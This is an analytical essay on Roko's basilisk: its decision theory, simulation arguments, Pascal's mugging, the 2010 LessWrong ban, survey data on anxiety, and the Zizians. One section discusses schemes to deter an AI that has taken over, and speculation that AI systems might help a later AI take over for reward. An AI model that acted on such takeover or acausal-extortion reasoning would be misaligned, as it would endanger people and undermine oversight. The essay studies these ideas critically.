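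So Alice must estimate *r*, the probability that Bob exists, runs the nine simulations and punishes refusals in them. If she refuses, she loses 90*r* on average, and helping is better only if *r* is above one in nine. If Bob ran a million simulations instead, the threshold would fall only to about one in ten. Running more than a few simulations therefore strengthens the threat very little.

That would change if the number of copies were evidence that they exist. Under the self-indication assumption, which some philosophers accept, you should favour hypotheses on which more people are in your position. If *r* starts at one in a hundred and Bob would run a thousand copies, this rule raises Alice's chance of being simulated to about 0.91. Bostrom objected that the rule would make a physicist almost certain of whichever theory of the universe implied the most observers, before anyone had tested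 it. Elga's principle doesn't require the rule, so someone can accept the verdict on Dr. Evil and still reject the rule.

### Whether indifference is justified

Elga tries to prove the principle with a thought experiment. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about how the coin landed, and so should still give heads a 10% chance.

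In this case, the coin landed heads exactly when the person who wakes is Al. If that person was 90% confident of being Al before taking this connection into account, he should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. His credence stays at 10% only if he started out thinking he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, so Elga concludes that he should have thought so.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. The man who wakes has lost his certainty about who he is, and he knows that his identity now matches the coin. Only somebody who already accepts equal credences can say that he has learned nothing about the toss from this. They calculate that he could start with any other credence in being Al without contradicting himself. Elga told them that the claim about the coin could be a premise with its own appeal,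 but they did not find it appealing. They still consider indifference reasonable when nothing favours either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), goes further and rejects the principle. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same precise probability, but nobody has that kind of reason to assign a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the second case, so Al's ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 0.5.

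Weatherson thinks the coin doesn't help, because its outcome becomes as uncertain as Al's identity. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. His neighbour Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. When she hears him celebrating a win, she learns that the die picked the winning horse. She had given each number a one-in-six chance, but her opinion about the die may now become as vague as her opinion about the horses.

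Weatherson also describes a woman called Morgan, whom Dr. Evil has accidentally duplicated infinitely many times. Each Morgan has a serial number she can't see. Indifference gives every number a probability of zero, although she certainly has one of them, so these probabilities break a standard rule of probability. An Alice with nine copies doesn't face this problem, though Weatherson thinks a related one arises without an actual infinity.

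Weatherson instead represents Al's opinion by a range of probabilities, the same for each possibility. The range might be from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1. This respects the symmetry between Al and the duplicate without inventing a precise number.

But Alice would need a very wide range of probabilities to escape the threat this way. If she knew that the copies existed and her chance of being one was between 0.2 and 0.8, refusing would lose her between 20 and 80, and helping would be better across the whole range. A range from 0 to 1 would leave the comparison undecided, which isn't an argument for refusing. To be sure that refusing was better, she would have to be more than 90% confident that she was the original, despite knowing about the copies. The disputes over indifference are a weak defence, and she has better grounds for doubting that Bob would run the simulations at all.

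### What Bob would gain

A simulated Alice can't help create Bob, so he gains only if the original Alice helped in 2026 because she feared she was simulated.

Suppose Bob runs nine simulations, each of which lowers his payoff by 1 because of the computing power it uses, and the copies choose as the original did. If she helped, he loses 9. If she refused, he loses 9 for running the simulations and another 45 for punishing the nine copies. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he would neither run the simulations nor punish the copies, because doing so can't change what the original did.

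An updateless Bob, who chooses the policy that looked best before he knew Alice's answer, might still run the simulations. If he expects no help without the threat, running nine simulations is worthwhile only when the original Alice's chance of giving in is above about 57%. With one simulation, the threshold is about 11%. He would therefore do best to run very few, enough to worry Alice without committing himself to much useless punishment.

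The bluffing problem still applies, because the original Alice can't see whether Bob will run nine simulations, one or none. In Elga's story, the Philosophy Defense Force never lies, and it sends its message while Dr. Evil can still surrender. Bob, by contrast, sends no message, and he doesn't exist until after the deadline.

A simulated Alice could follow the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that Bob would not have bothered to simulate her, so the reasoning doesn't prove that Alice is the original. It does lower *r*, the probability that any such copies exist, and helping makes sense only if *r* is above about one in nine.

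### What other simulators might want

Alice might also be in a simulation that has nothing to do with Bob. Someone might be running it to study the 2020s, to test a machine that appears in the simulated world a few years later, or to find people who refuse to give in to threats. Let *s* be the chance that she is in a simulation where refusing brings a loss of 100, and *t* the chance that she is in one where helping Bob brings the same loss. Helping is better only if *s* exceeds *t* by more than 0.1.

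Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender, partly because the Earth's fate might then depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and each to be tortured if it surrendered. After reading the message, he would think that he was probably one of those brains. The Force could respond with thousands of its own brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

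Suppose someone who disapproved of Bob ran 90 simulated Alices and punished those who helped. With the original and Bob's nine, there would be 100 Alices. She would now lose 9 on average by refusing and 100 by helping.

If Alice is the original, her choice also affects other people, because Bob might go on to harm many of them and only the original's help can bring that closer. Suppose she cares about everyone equally and knows that there are nine simulated copies. If she refuses, the copies lose 900 in total. If she helps, each of the ten Alices loses 10, and any harm Bob does to others because of her help adds to that loss. If that harm is greater than 800, as it would be with nine more victims losing 100 each, she should refuse, even though she is probably in a simulation.

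### Turning the argument on the superintelligence

Some people have proposed using the same reasoning to protect humanity from a dangerous AI. Rolf Nelson suggested a version on a mailing list in 2007. If people succeed in building a friendly superintelligence, they could later simulate unfriendly ones. An unfriendly AI that had really taken over would then have to consider that it might be in one of those simulations, and might treat people better.

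Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes a scheme in which a successful civilization would simulate societies on the verge of building powerful AI. If a simulated AI took over but bound itself to leave the people on its Earth alone, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people could expect, at best, a server to run on. The AI would have to bind itself before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real.

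An AI that spared humanity would lose one planet if it were in the real world and gain ten if it were in a simulation. If it cared only about how many planets it controlled, it should spare people whenever its chance of being simulated was above one in eleven. That is close to Alice's threshold of one in ten.

Matolcsi wants this to be an offer, and thinks the AI should end up glad the simulators created it. Soares argued that a capable AI would ignore people who threatened to mistreat its simulated copies, since giving in would only encourage threats. The offer of planets avoids that objection. Soares also saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans, when they might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would be among the most likely to simulate this moment in history, and would probably care about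 the people in it.

One large advantage of the proposal over Bob's threat is that people can publish it before the AI exists. Matolcsi hopes the AI will read the essay and treat it as evidence of what people would do. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses the AI directly and gives it reasons not to exterminate humanity.

An AI that reads these promises must still judge whether anyone will keep them. The simulators would have already escaped disaster, and what they gave up would benefit people in other possible worlds where things went badly. Matolcsi expects to feel less strongly about the plan after a million safe years, so making a commitment now seemed important. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, doubted that this would work. Dai compared it to a child promising to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures,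 a promise the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would spend a hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. Dai thought that even this fraction might matter more to people of the far future than it does to us.

Dai also no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, though it still seemed better to Dai than any other specific approach. Dai wrote that a future self who followed it would do so because it seemed right at the time, not because of a past commitment. Bob's threat has the same weakness, since he too would have what he wanted by the time he could run the simulations.

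One commenter thought the AI might spare people even if it saw only a 50% chance that the promise would be kept. That may be true, but the AI would then be responding to its own uncertainty. The survivors, like Bob, could let it believe in the simulations and never run them.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that an AI that won could run simulations too. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of success and would run 1,000 simulations if it succeeded. Because the AI would be far more likely to win, it would need to run only about 100 simulations after winning to make its younger self roughly 90% confident that humans were not testing it. Bushnaq doubted that the number of simulations would matter to an AI that cared about its total number of planets across all possible worlds. Such an AI would compare the chance of human success with the number of planets humans would give it. At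 a 1% chance, humans would have to give it more than 99 planets in total to make up for the one it gave up, however many simulations they divided them among. The number of copies matters much more to someone like Alice, who cares what will happen to her.

*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), from Nelson's blog, lists further ways the plan could fail. The AI might be unable to conceive of being in a simulation, it might have a policy of ignoring coercion, or other reasons to simulate it might outweigh this one. Nelson also notes that people never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and that this may be true of other powerful minds. In an earlier post, he guessed that even Elga would not really surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

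Matolcsi thinks it likely that we live in a simulation, but tentatively concludes that this shouldn't affect what we do, because we don't know what our simulators want from us beyond ordinary decency. An AI that has just taken over is better able to guess what human simulators want from it. Matolcsi's simulations would test the AI, and the humans around it would preferably be unconscious or played by willing actors, so anyone who knows that she is conscious has some evidence that she isn't in one.

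Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems might help a later AI take over because they expect it to reward them afterwards.

### Simulators above Bob

Bob may have to worry about simulators as well. Bostrom noted that if simulated civilizations can run simulations, there may be many levels of reality, and nobody could be sure of living in the unsimulated one. Everyone, including people who run simulations, would then have to consider that someone might reward or punish them for how they behaved.

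A young superintelligence deciding whether to torture people is a natural subject for such a test. Under Matolcsi's proposal, even an AI that earned its ten planets would have to accept limits on torturing sentient beings there. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is testing him and will make him lose 1,000 if he is cruel. He then loses an average of 15, instead of 5, when he punishes a refusal. If Bob is updateless and expects no help without the threat, the chance that Alice gives in would have to be above 23%, up from about 9%, for the threat to be worth making.

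But he can't be sure what the examiner would want. It might prefer ruthless machines, or be looking for something neither he nor Alice would think of. It might also have an examiner of its own.

The possibility of a test may not restrain Bob forever. Matolcsi expects an AI that spreads through space to become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to create such a large world. Bob would lose nothing by waiting until then to punish anyone, because Alice made her choice in 2026.

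## Small probabilities, small contributions and rival threats

An agent like Bob may not be especially improbable. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes him as something that could originate on this planet within a few decades. Readers who agree may find the threat more frightening, since Bob can't punish anyone unless he exists. Premise 2 is that Alice can speed his arrival, but the more certain he is to arrive on time without her, the less her help can change.

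LessWrong's page on *Roko's basilisk* describes an Alice who is certain that Bob will someday exist. The date is still open, so he can still want her help. Suppose the gain of 50 is what he gets by arriving ten years sooner, and each of those years is worth the same to him. If Alice's help would bring him forward by only one year, it secures a tenth of the gain. Call this fraction *d*. The inequality used earlier to compare punishing with bluffing then becomes

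(*h*₁ − *h*₀) × 50*d* > (1 − *h*₁) × 5.

If the threat raises Alice's chance of helping from 0.01 to 0.5, the left side is 24.5*d* and the right side is 2.5. Punishing is then worthwhile only if *d* is above about 0.102, and even a whole year falls slightly short of that.

Very few people could make a superintelligence arrive a year sooner. If Alice turns down a job at the company that will build Bob, the company will probably hire someone else. Suppose *d* is one in a million, which is about five minutes out of the ten years. Bob then gains roughly 0.000025 in extra help from the threat and loses 2.5 in punishments. If he threatened a harm of a million and inflicted it after only one refusal in 100,000, he would roughly break even. That assumes Alice can tell him from a bluffer, which she probably can't.

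Her help might also speed up a competitor of Bob's. Suppose her donation has a 60% chance of getting Bob built sooner and a 40% chance of putting a competitor ahead and delaying him by the same amount. The donation is then worth only a fifth as much to him as one that was certain to help his builders.

### Threatening a group

These calculations cover only Alice, but Roko imagined a threat against all potential donors, and a group can make a difference even when no single member does. Suppose any ten of twenty engineers could build Bob, and none of them would do it without the threat. Because of the threat, fifteen join the project and five refuse. Bob gains 50 from the threat and loses 25 by punishing the five, so the policy leaves him better off. Yet if any one of the fifteen had also refused, the other fourteen would still have built him on time.

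An engineer can't dismiss the threat just because the project would have succeeded without her. Bob cares about how much the threat increases the total contribution of everyone it covers, and premise 2 should allow for that.

The same example shows why Bob would not threaten the whole world. If each punishment uses up 5, ten punishments cancel a gain of 50. If a billion people refused, each punishment would have to use up less than 0.00000005 for him to gain overall. A wider threat might bring in more than 50, but most of the people it added would contribute almost nothing and would still need punishing if they refused. Bob would do better to threaten a few key builders than people who have merely read about the basilisk. The builders are also the people most likely to understand how he will make decisions, and they could respond by building something else.

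Other superintelligences might make the threat less worthwhile for Bob. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* considers whether he might one day meet a machine that cares about living things and takes some of his territory because he tortured people. If this possibility lowered his expected share of the universe by even a millionth, the threat would have to gain him at least that much to make up for it. The real risk to him is probably far smaller, according to the essay, since friendly machines might be outnumbered or too far away to reach him. But a small risk would be enough to outweigh the benefit of a five-minute head start.

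### Pascal's wager and the other gods

Alice may still worry that a small chance of terrible punishment is enough reason to help. In Blaise Pascal's wager, the believer risks something finite for an infinite reward, so any probability above zero justifies the risk.

Many writers have compared Roko's basilisk to Pascal's wager. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* treats the basilisk as a variation on the wager, and *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* examines how it draws on older religious arguments. RationalWiki described it as a futurist version of the wager that people used to promote certain beliefs about AI, or even to ask for money. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* objects that nobody has given an example of anyone using Roko's argument that way.

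Roko was arguing against building an agent that would make such threats. The popular version of his argument recommends giving in to them, so anyone defending it must answer the usual objections to Pascal's wager.

The best known of these objections is that there are many possible gods, and worshipping one may anger another. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of a God of Atheism who hides from the world to test people's scepticism and tortures believers for eternity. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* applies the objection to the basilisk. We can easily think of many goals that a future machine might punish people for not pursuing, and there is no obvious way to know which machine to bet on.

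Some of these machines might punish Alice for helping. In Ben Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (Sci Phi Journal, 2022), the AI arrives much as people had predicted but finds its own existence a burden. It decides not to destroy itself, because too many innocent people would suffer, and instead punishes the people who helped to create it.

### The difference between two probabilities

Let *p* be the chance that some machine will punish Alice if she refuses, and *q* the chance that one will punish her if she helps. Call the harm *H*, and assume it is the same either way. Refusing loses her *pH* on average, and helping loses her 10 + *qH*. Helping is therefore better only if

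(*p* − *q*) × *H* > 10.

When *H* is 100, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than 0.1, and when *H* is a million, by more than 0.00001.

| *p* | *q* | *H* | (*p* − *q*) × *H* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Help |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | −10,000 | Refuse |

A harsher punishment makes a small difference between *p* and *q* matter more, but it can't change which is larger. If *q* is larger than *p*, even the worst imaginable torture is a reason to refuse. So once the stakes are high enough, the argument depends on whether *p* is larger or smaller than *q*.

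Some versions make the punishment infinite, which makes this harder. If *p* and *q* are both above zero, helping and refusing each have an infinite expected loss, so ordinary expected-utility reasoning can't rank them.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that someone who has thought hard about the basilisk should try to speed up AI even at a probability of 0.1%, since nothing would matter more to her under torture than making it stop. But 0.1% is only a value for *p*, and the choice also depends on *q*. If *q* is 0.05%, helping is better whenever *H* is above 20,000. If *q* is 0.2%, helping is not better at any value of *H*, and someone who followed the essay's advice would double her risk of torture.

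Some arguments that seem to strengthen the threat raise *p* and *q* together. The opening post of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* proposes that thinking about the basilisk is evidence for it. Suppose only one person in 10,000 thinks about it in an ordinary world, but almost everyone does in a universe filled with simulations of people thinking about it. When Alice notices that she is thinking about it, her odds of being in the second kind of universe should rise by a factor of about 10,000. But her odds of being in a universe full of simulated people who will suffer if they decide to help should rise by the same factor.

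*Is acausal extortion possible?* points out that if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, its alien extortionist is certain to exist in some branch, however unlikely the scenario sounds. The enormous number of people the alien simulates might then make up for how small that branch is. By the same reasoning, another branch contains an alien that simulates just as many people and tortures those who obey the first one.

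### Which threat is likelier

Our ignorance about future machines is no reason to think that *p* and *q* are equal. People who dismiss the basilisk go too far if they mean this when they say, as they often do, that ignorance makes the threats cancel out. Suppose both are around one in a thousand and the harm is a million. Helping is then a mistake only if *p* is at most about 1% larger than *q*, and ignorance gives no reason to expect them to be that close.

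It is more reasonable to say that Alice doesn't know whether *p* or *q* is larger. Suppose *p* − *q* is either 0.001 or −0.001. If she thinks these equally likely, the expected difference is zero and she should keep her 10. If she leans towards the first by 51% to 49%, the expected difference is 0.00002. For a harm of a million, that is worth 20, which is more than the 10 she would give up, so she should help. Nobody's judgement about unbuilt machines is accurate enough to tell 51% from 50%. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people who have learned to think with numbers can cope with probabilities of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but are more likely to confuse themselves at one in a billion. Here, changing a guess by one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision.

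Defenders of the basilisk think they have better grounds for a positive difference. Almost any machine with goals would want to exist so that it could pursue them, whereas a machine that resented its creators would be peculiar. Roko's version of the threat is also simple and widely known. A threat to punish people for obeying Roko's basilisk would be more complicated and less well known, so a machine that made it could expect to influence fewer people.

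These are reasons to think Bob would want Alice's help, but a bluffer would want it just as much. Bob's rivals also want to exist, and if only one superintelligence can come first, helping Bob hurts their chances. Evidence that superintelligence is coming soon also makes the rivals more likely to exist.

The effect of rivals depends on whom they punish. Rivals that punish everyone who hasn't helped them weaken Bob's threat without cancelling it. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely machines will be built, and each would punish everyone who hadn't helped it. Alice is certain to suffer if she helps none of them, and has a 90% chance of suffering if she helps Bob. Helping Bob lowers her risk by 0.1, so she breaks even at a harm of 100 and should help at any greater harm.

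Now suppose Bob's nine rivals leave bystanders alone and punish only people who helped a competitor. Alice has a 10% chance of punishment if she refuses and a 90% chance if she helps Bob, so the difference is −0.8. A rival has some reason to treat Bob's helpers more harshly than bystanders, since the helpers may have prevented it from existing, while bystanders only failed to help it.

According to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the LessWrong user Interstice objected to the basilisk because so many possible superintelligences would compete for influence over people that nobody could make an informed decision to obey one of them. Interstice also thought the others would have an incentive to torture anyone who obeyed it.

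According to the essay, this is suspicious because timeless decision theory was meant to help agents solve coordination problems. Machines that can compete through acausal threats should also be able to cooperate, and would gain more by doing so.

Rival machines might cooperate, but they might do so by agreeing to stop threatening people altogether. The essay discusses such a possibility as acausal normalcy, the idea that widely separated minds might follow rules that benefit them all, including a rule against torture. It raises the concern that the rules would not cover humans, much as people leave other animals out of their agreements because animals can't bargain. The machines could then jointly demand that people help build one of them. But the ones that never got built would gain nothing by this in the actual world, and each machine would still prefer help for itself. The machines would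 also have to know enough about one another to trust the agreement. The essay gives no reason to think a joint demand is more likely than a joint agreement to leave people alone.

Some machines might dislike people who give in to extortion, since giving in encourages more of it. This adds less to *q* than it may seem to, because a machine that opposed extortion out of concern for people would be unlikely to torture the victims and more likely to act against Bob. The rivals that matter most here are therefore about as cruel as he is.

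A machine with a grudge wouldn't need Alice to predict it, because it would punish people for its own satisfaction, like the AI in Roth's story. It could resent refusers, but it is perhaps more likely to resent people who did something than people who did nothing. If the doubts about Bob's incentives are right, such machines account for much of what is left of both *p* and *q*, and Bob's wish to exist is little help in judging which is larger.

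### Pascal's mugging

Someone might still think *p* is slightly larger than *q* and feel obliged to give in because the threatened harm is so great. Yudkowsky named this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In one of his examples, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out.

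In Bostrom's later version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal thinks this unlikely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until Pascal hands over the wallet for a promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The mugger's promises can stay finite as long as they grow faster than Pascal's confidence in them shrinks. If Pascal always reasons this way, anyone can take his money repeatedly.

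*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the basilisk isn't a Pascal's mugging. The mugger's powers could come from anywhere, and for every disaster he describes there is an equally plausible benefit. Bob would belong to the same physical universe as Alice, and people like her would have built him. Because of this difference, calling the basilisk a mugging doesn't refute it. But even if Bob is likely to exist, he may be unlikely to carry out his threat. If Alice thinks *p* exceeds *q* by one in a billion and helps because the torture might last for billions of years, she is reasoning as Pascal did.

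One response is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing can count as worse than a loss of 1,000, Alice should refuse unless *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.01, whatever Bob threatens. But she would then accept a 0.9% chance of the worst torture imaginable to avoid losing 10. Near the limit, she would also hardly care whether a disaster hurt a million people or a billion. Raising the limit makes these attitudes less extreme, but it also protects her less, since at a limit of a million, a difference of just over 0.00001 is again enough to make her help.

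She could instead ignore very small probabilities, such as anything below one in a million. This rule would deal with most muggers, but it would also let her take 20,000 separate risks of one in two million, which together give her about a 1% chance of disaster. Whether the rule applies also depends on how she describes the danger. The chance that Bob will arrive in 2060 and punish her in 2061 may be small enough to ignore, while the chance that some machine will punish her at some time is not.

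Bigger claims may deserve less belief. If the probability of a punishment falls at least as fast as its severity rises, a threatener gains nothing by exaggerating. For example, if *p* − *q* is 0.01 at a harm of 100 and 0.000001 at a harm of a million, the expected loss is 1 in both cases, and Alice should refuse. This discount is sensible for strangers, who can name any number, but harder to justify for a superintelligence, which might find it almost as easy to run a simulation for a thousand years as for a hundred.

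The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more specific penalty in reply to Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Hardly anyone can have power over the fate of a vast number of people who have no similar power in return, so a claim to have such power should start with a correspondingly low probability. But Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who applied this penalty strictly would have to reject a theory on which she could affect a great many people, even if the evidence for it would otherwise be overwhelming.

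The penalty would count against a donor's belief that her gift would determine when a superintelligence arrived and how many billions of people it saved. It would count much less against a threat by Bob to torture only Alice, because there would be one victim, even if the torture lasted a very long time.

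## What belief in the threat has done to people

People can act on these probabilities even when they get them badly wrong. If Alice is convinced that Bob will punish her, she may give away money she can't spare or lie awake at night, whether or not anyone ever builds him. Because people can misjudge whether a threat is credible, finding out what the basilisk has done to them requires separate evidence, which has no bearing on what Bob would do.

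### Whether ignorance would protect anyone

Only people who have heard the argument are supposed to be in danger, because Bob's threat can't influence anyone else. Suppose a hundred people could help him and only forty have heard the argument. If he also punishes the other sixty, he loses 300 and gains nothing, so he should spare them if he punishes in order to influence people.

Ordinary blackmail works in a similar way. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that a blackmailer gains power over his victim only when she learns of the threat.

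Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information, such as the design of a nuclear weapon, that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. His definition excludes harm from false information, such as the false belief that a safe medicine causes cancer. If the argument for the basilisk is unsound, the harm done by believing it is also excluded. Many people use the term more loosely, for any idea that might hurt those who learn it.

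One of Bostrom's categories, the ideological hazard, fits the basilisk better. It covers information that leads people astray because of what else they believe. In his example, a man is committed to obeying a certain scripture but doesn't know that it contains a command to drink sea water. Telling him about the command might kill him, even though the information is true. The basilisk is likewise most likely to hurt someone who already thinks that a copy of her would be her, and that she must act on tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

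A spiteful Bob would hurt Alice whatever she knew, so ignorance wouldn't protect her. If Bob wants influence instead, hearing the argument does little to expose her to him, because reading a web page can't help her tell him from someone who is bluffing.

### The deletion and the ban

Roko wrote in the post that the idea had already given terrible nightmares to one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. He wanted to spare other readers the nightmares. He also thought that people who imagined a superintelligence blackmailing them in enough detail might give it a motive to carry out the threat, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this would know enough to succeed.

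RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the notice Eliezer Yudkowsky left in place of Roko's post. He wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this was reason enough to remove it even if nothing in it was true.

The ban lasted until October 2015. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a post was deleted, hoping to get harmful regulation passed and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. According to RationalWiki, people on the forum took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't yield. Unlike Bob, this user could announce the threat in advance.

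Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had been shocked because Roko thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, and promptly published it. Yudkowsky had never believed Roko's version, but he was afraid that some variant might work. He thought it didn't matter how likely the variants were, since nobody stood to gain from hearing any of them. He called his outburst foolish and the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

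Yudkowsky's rule is sensible for ideas that can only do harm. But Roko was objecting to a goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for a future AI, and if the objection had been right, people designing such an AI would have needed to know, though Roko could have told them privately. The deletion also removed the discussion under the post, so readers who came across the idea elsewhere couldn't see how other users had answered it.

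Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Something similar happened to the basilisk. For several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about it, and outsiders took LessWrong's ban as proof that the site's users accepted the argument. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned it, and Slate ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. When a 2016 survey asked people where they had read the argument, 20.2% named Roko's post and 19.6% named RationalWiki.

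### How many people worried

The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes "uproar and anxiety" on LessWrong in 2010. The only substantial figures come from a 2016 survey of the forum's readers and people who had moved to related sites. About half of the 3,083 respondents answered a question on whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | People | Share |
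|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxious, but put it down to being a general worrier | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 1,275 | 79.4% |

For that question, even a second of anxiety counted. Another question asked for the longest time people had spent worrying. Of the 1,518 who answered, 714 said they hadn't worried, 711 chose an hour or less, and 93 chose a day or more. Only 25 had worried for a week or longer, five of them for over a year.

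According to the published analysis of the survey, 93.8% of worriers stopped worrying within an hour. That figure wrongly includes people who had never worried. Without them, the share is about 88%.

The answers are also inconsistent. 804 people reported at least a few seconds of worry, but only 331 had said they ever felt anxious. Some may have counted any time spent thinking about the argument as worry.

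Far fewer people, 75 or about 5% of those who answered, said without qualification that the argument was correct, and eight of them had also said they didn't know what the argument was. When asked whether such thought experiments were dangerous, 253 people said yes because the experiments make everybody involved look foolish, while only 199 gave reasons to do with decision theory.

The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't apply to the general public, or even to everyone who read LessWrong. People the idea had driven away from the forum probably didn't answer. Frightened people might also have avoided the questions, although only eight respondents declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the first question after the basilisk section. A few other respondents may have been joking.

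The survey establishes that some people worried for months or years, and suggests that this was rare in a group where nearly three-quarters knew the argument. It can't show how common such worry is now that many more people have heard of the basilisk and superintelligence seems much closer than it did in 2016.

Slate's writer quoted a friend who thought belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic respondents were more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the chances much more.

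### Distress and advice

Roko left LessWrong after the deletion and removed everything he had written there. He came back briefly a few months later and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and had never even found the link that first got him thinking about the future of technology. He put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500.

As of 2023, a new user worried about the basilisk or something like it appeared on LessWrong about once a month. One had been thinking about such threats for ten months. By then, this person mainly feared having already thought about them in too much detail, though they had only imagined an AI, an alien or a human in a fairly general way.

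Yudkowsky's original warning could easily make this fear worse, because if thinking about the threat in detail creates the danger, then checking whether one is safe seems dangerous too. But he was warning against thinking in enough detail to give a real superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat, and imagining a few of its likely traits is nowhere near that detailed.

One of the forum's moderators noticed that explanations seldom helped these users for long. They would accept an explanation, then ask about some special case it didn't cover. The moderator thought that for many of them, worrying led to more worrying, and suggested finding something else interesting to think about. The moderator also suggested sleep, exercise, even a ten-minute walk, and talking to a friend in person or by video instead of by text. For people who couldn't shake the worry, the moderator recommended a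 therapist, and possibly a psychiatrist to check for depression or an anxiety disorder.

The moderator admitted that this was experience and guesswork, having never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But the moderator knew roughly a hundred people who took the idea of bargaining with distant minds seriously and lived ordinary lives without fearing it.

The moderator also argued that people should stop thinking about such bargaining, because thinking about it is dangerous if the bargaining is risky, and worrying is a waste of time if it isn't. This argument is a little hasty, because thinking about a danger can also reveal how to avoid it. A commenter complained that advice about feelings doesn't answer the question a frightened person is asking.

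That person deserves an answer, and there are good ones. But no answer can cover every variation someone might think of, and people don't demand that every possible danger be ruled out before they get on a plane. Someone who has understood the main objections and is still frightened months later is unlikely to get relief from another one.

### The Zizians

The most serious reports about the basilisk concern a small group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been on the fringes of the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. Outsiders call them the Zizians. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025) described the group as implicated in at least six murders since 2022. One victim was a US Border Patrol agent who died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025. *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* (Al-Sibai) reported that LaSota's followers had allegedly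 killed him, and The Nation (2025) also referred to an alleged killing spree. These were accusations when the articles appeared, and a journalist's count of deaths linked to a group does not establish who killed anyone.

The connection with the basilisk is looser still. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), an introduction to Evan Ratliff's investigation for WIRED, lists the basilisk among several ideas a reader needs explained, along with timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism". Kay's *Zizians* (2026), a review of a partisan book by Andy Ngo, gives it a larger part. According to the review, the book shows how LaSota turned the basilisk and fears of AI doom into a cult tied to eight deaths. That is Ngo's interpretation, and it would take much more evidence to show that the basilisk led anyone to kill.

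There is better evidence that LaSota was frightened. In 2025 the New York Times quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

LaSota feared nearly the reverse of Roko's threat. Roko's agent would punish people who did too little to make the future go well, while the machines she feared would punish her for trying. If she had given in, she would have stopped trying to save the world. So even if this fear influenced what she did, she was not obeying Roko's basilisk.

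Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the newspaper that people who think AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody are already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. This broader explanation seems more plausible than blaming one thought experiment, since well over a thousand people in the 2016 survey knew the argument and very few had worried about it for even a day. But a leader could use the idea to control frightened followers by claiming to know what the machine wants, and 330 respondents considered such thought experiments dangerous for social reasons of this kind.

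### Believers who build the machine

Nobody seems to have documented a case of someone going to work on AI because of the threat. The nearest thing is an exchange that RationalWiki reports from under the original post. Roko answered "sure" when someone asked whether he was really following his own plan of buying lottery tickets and pledging the winnings to AI research.

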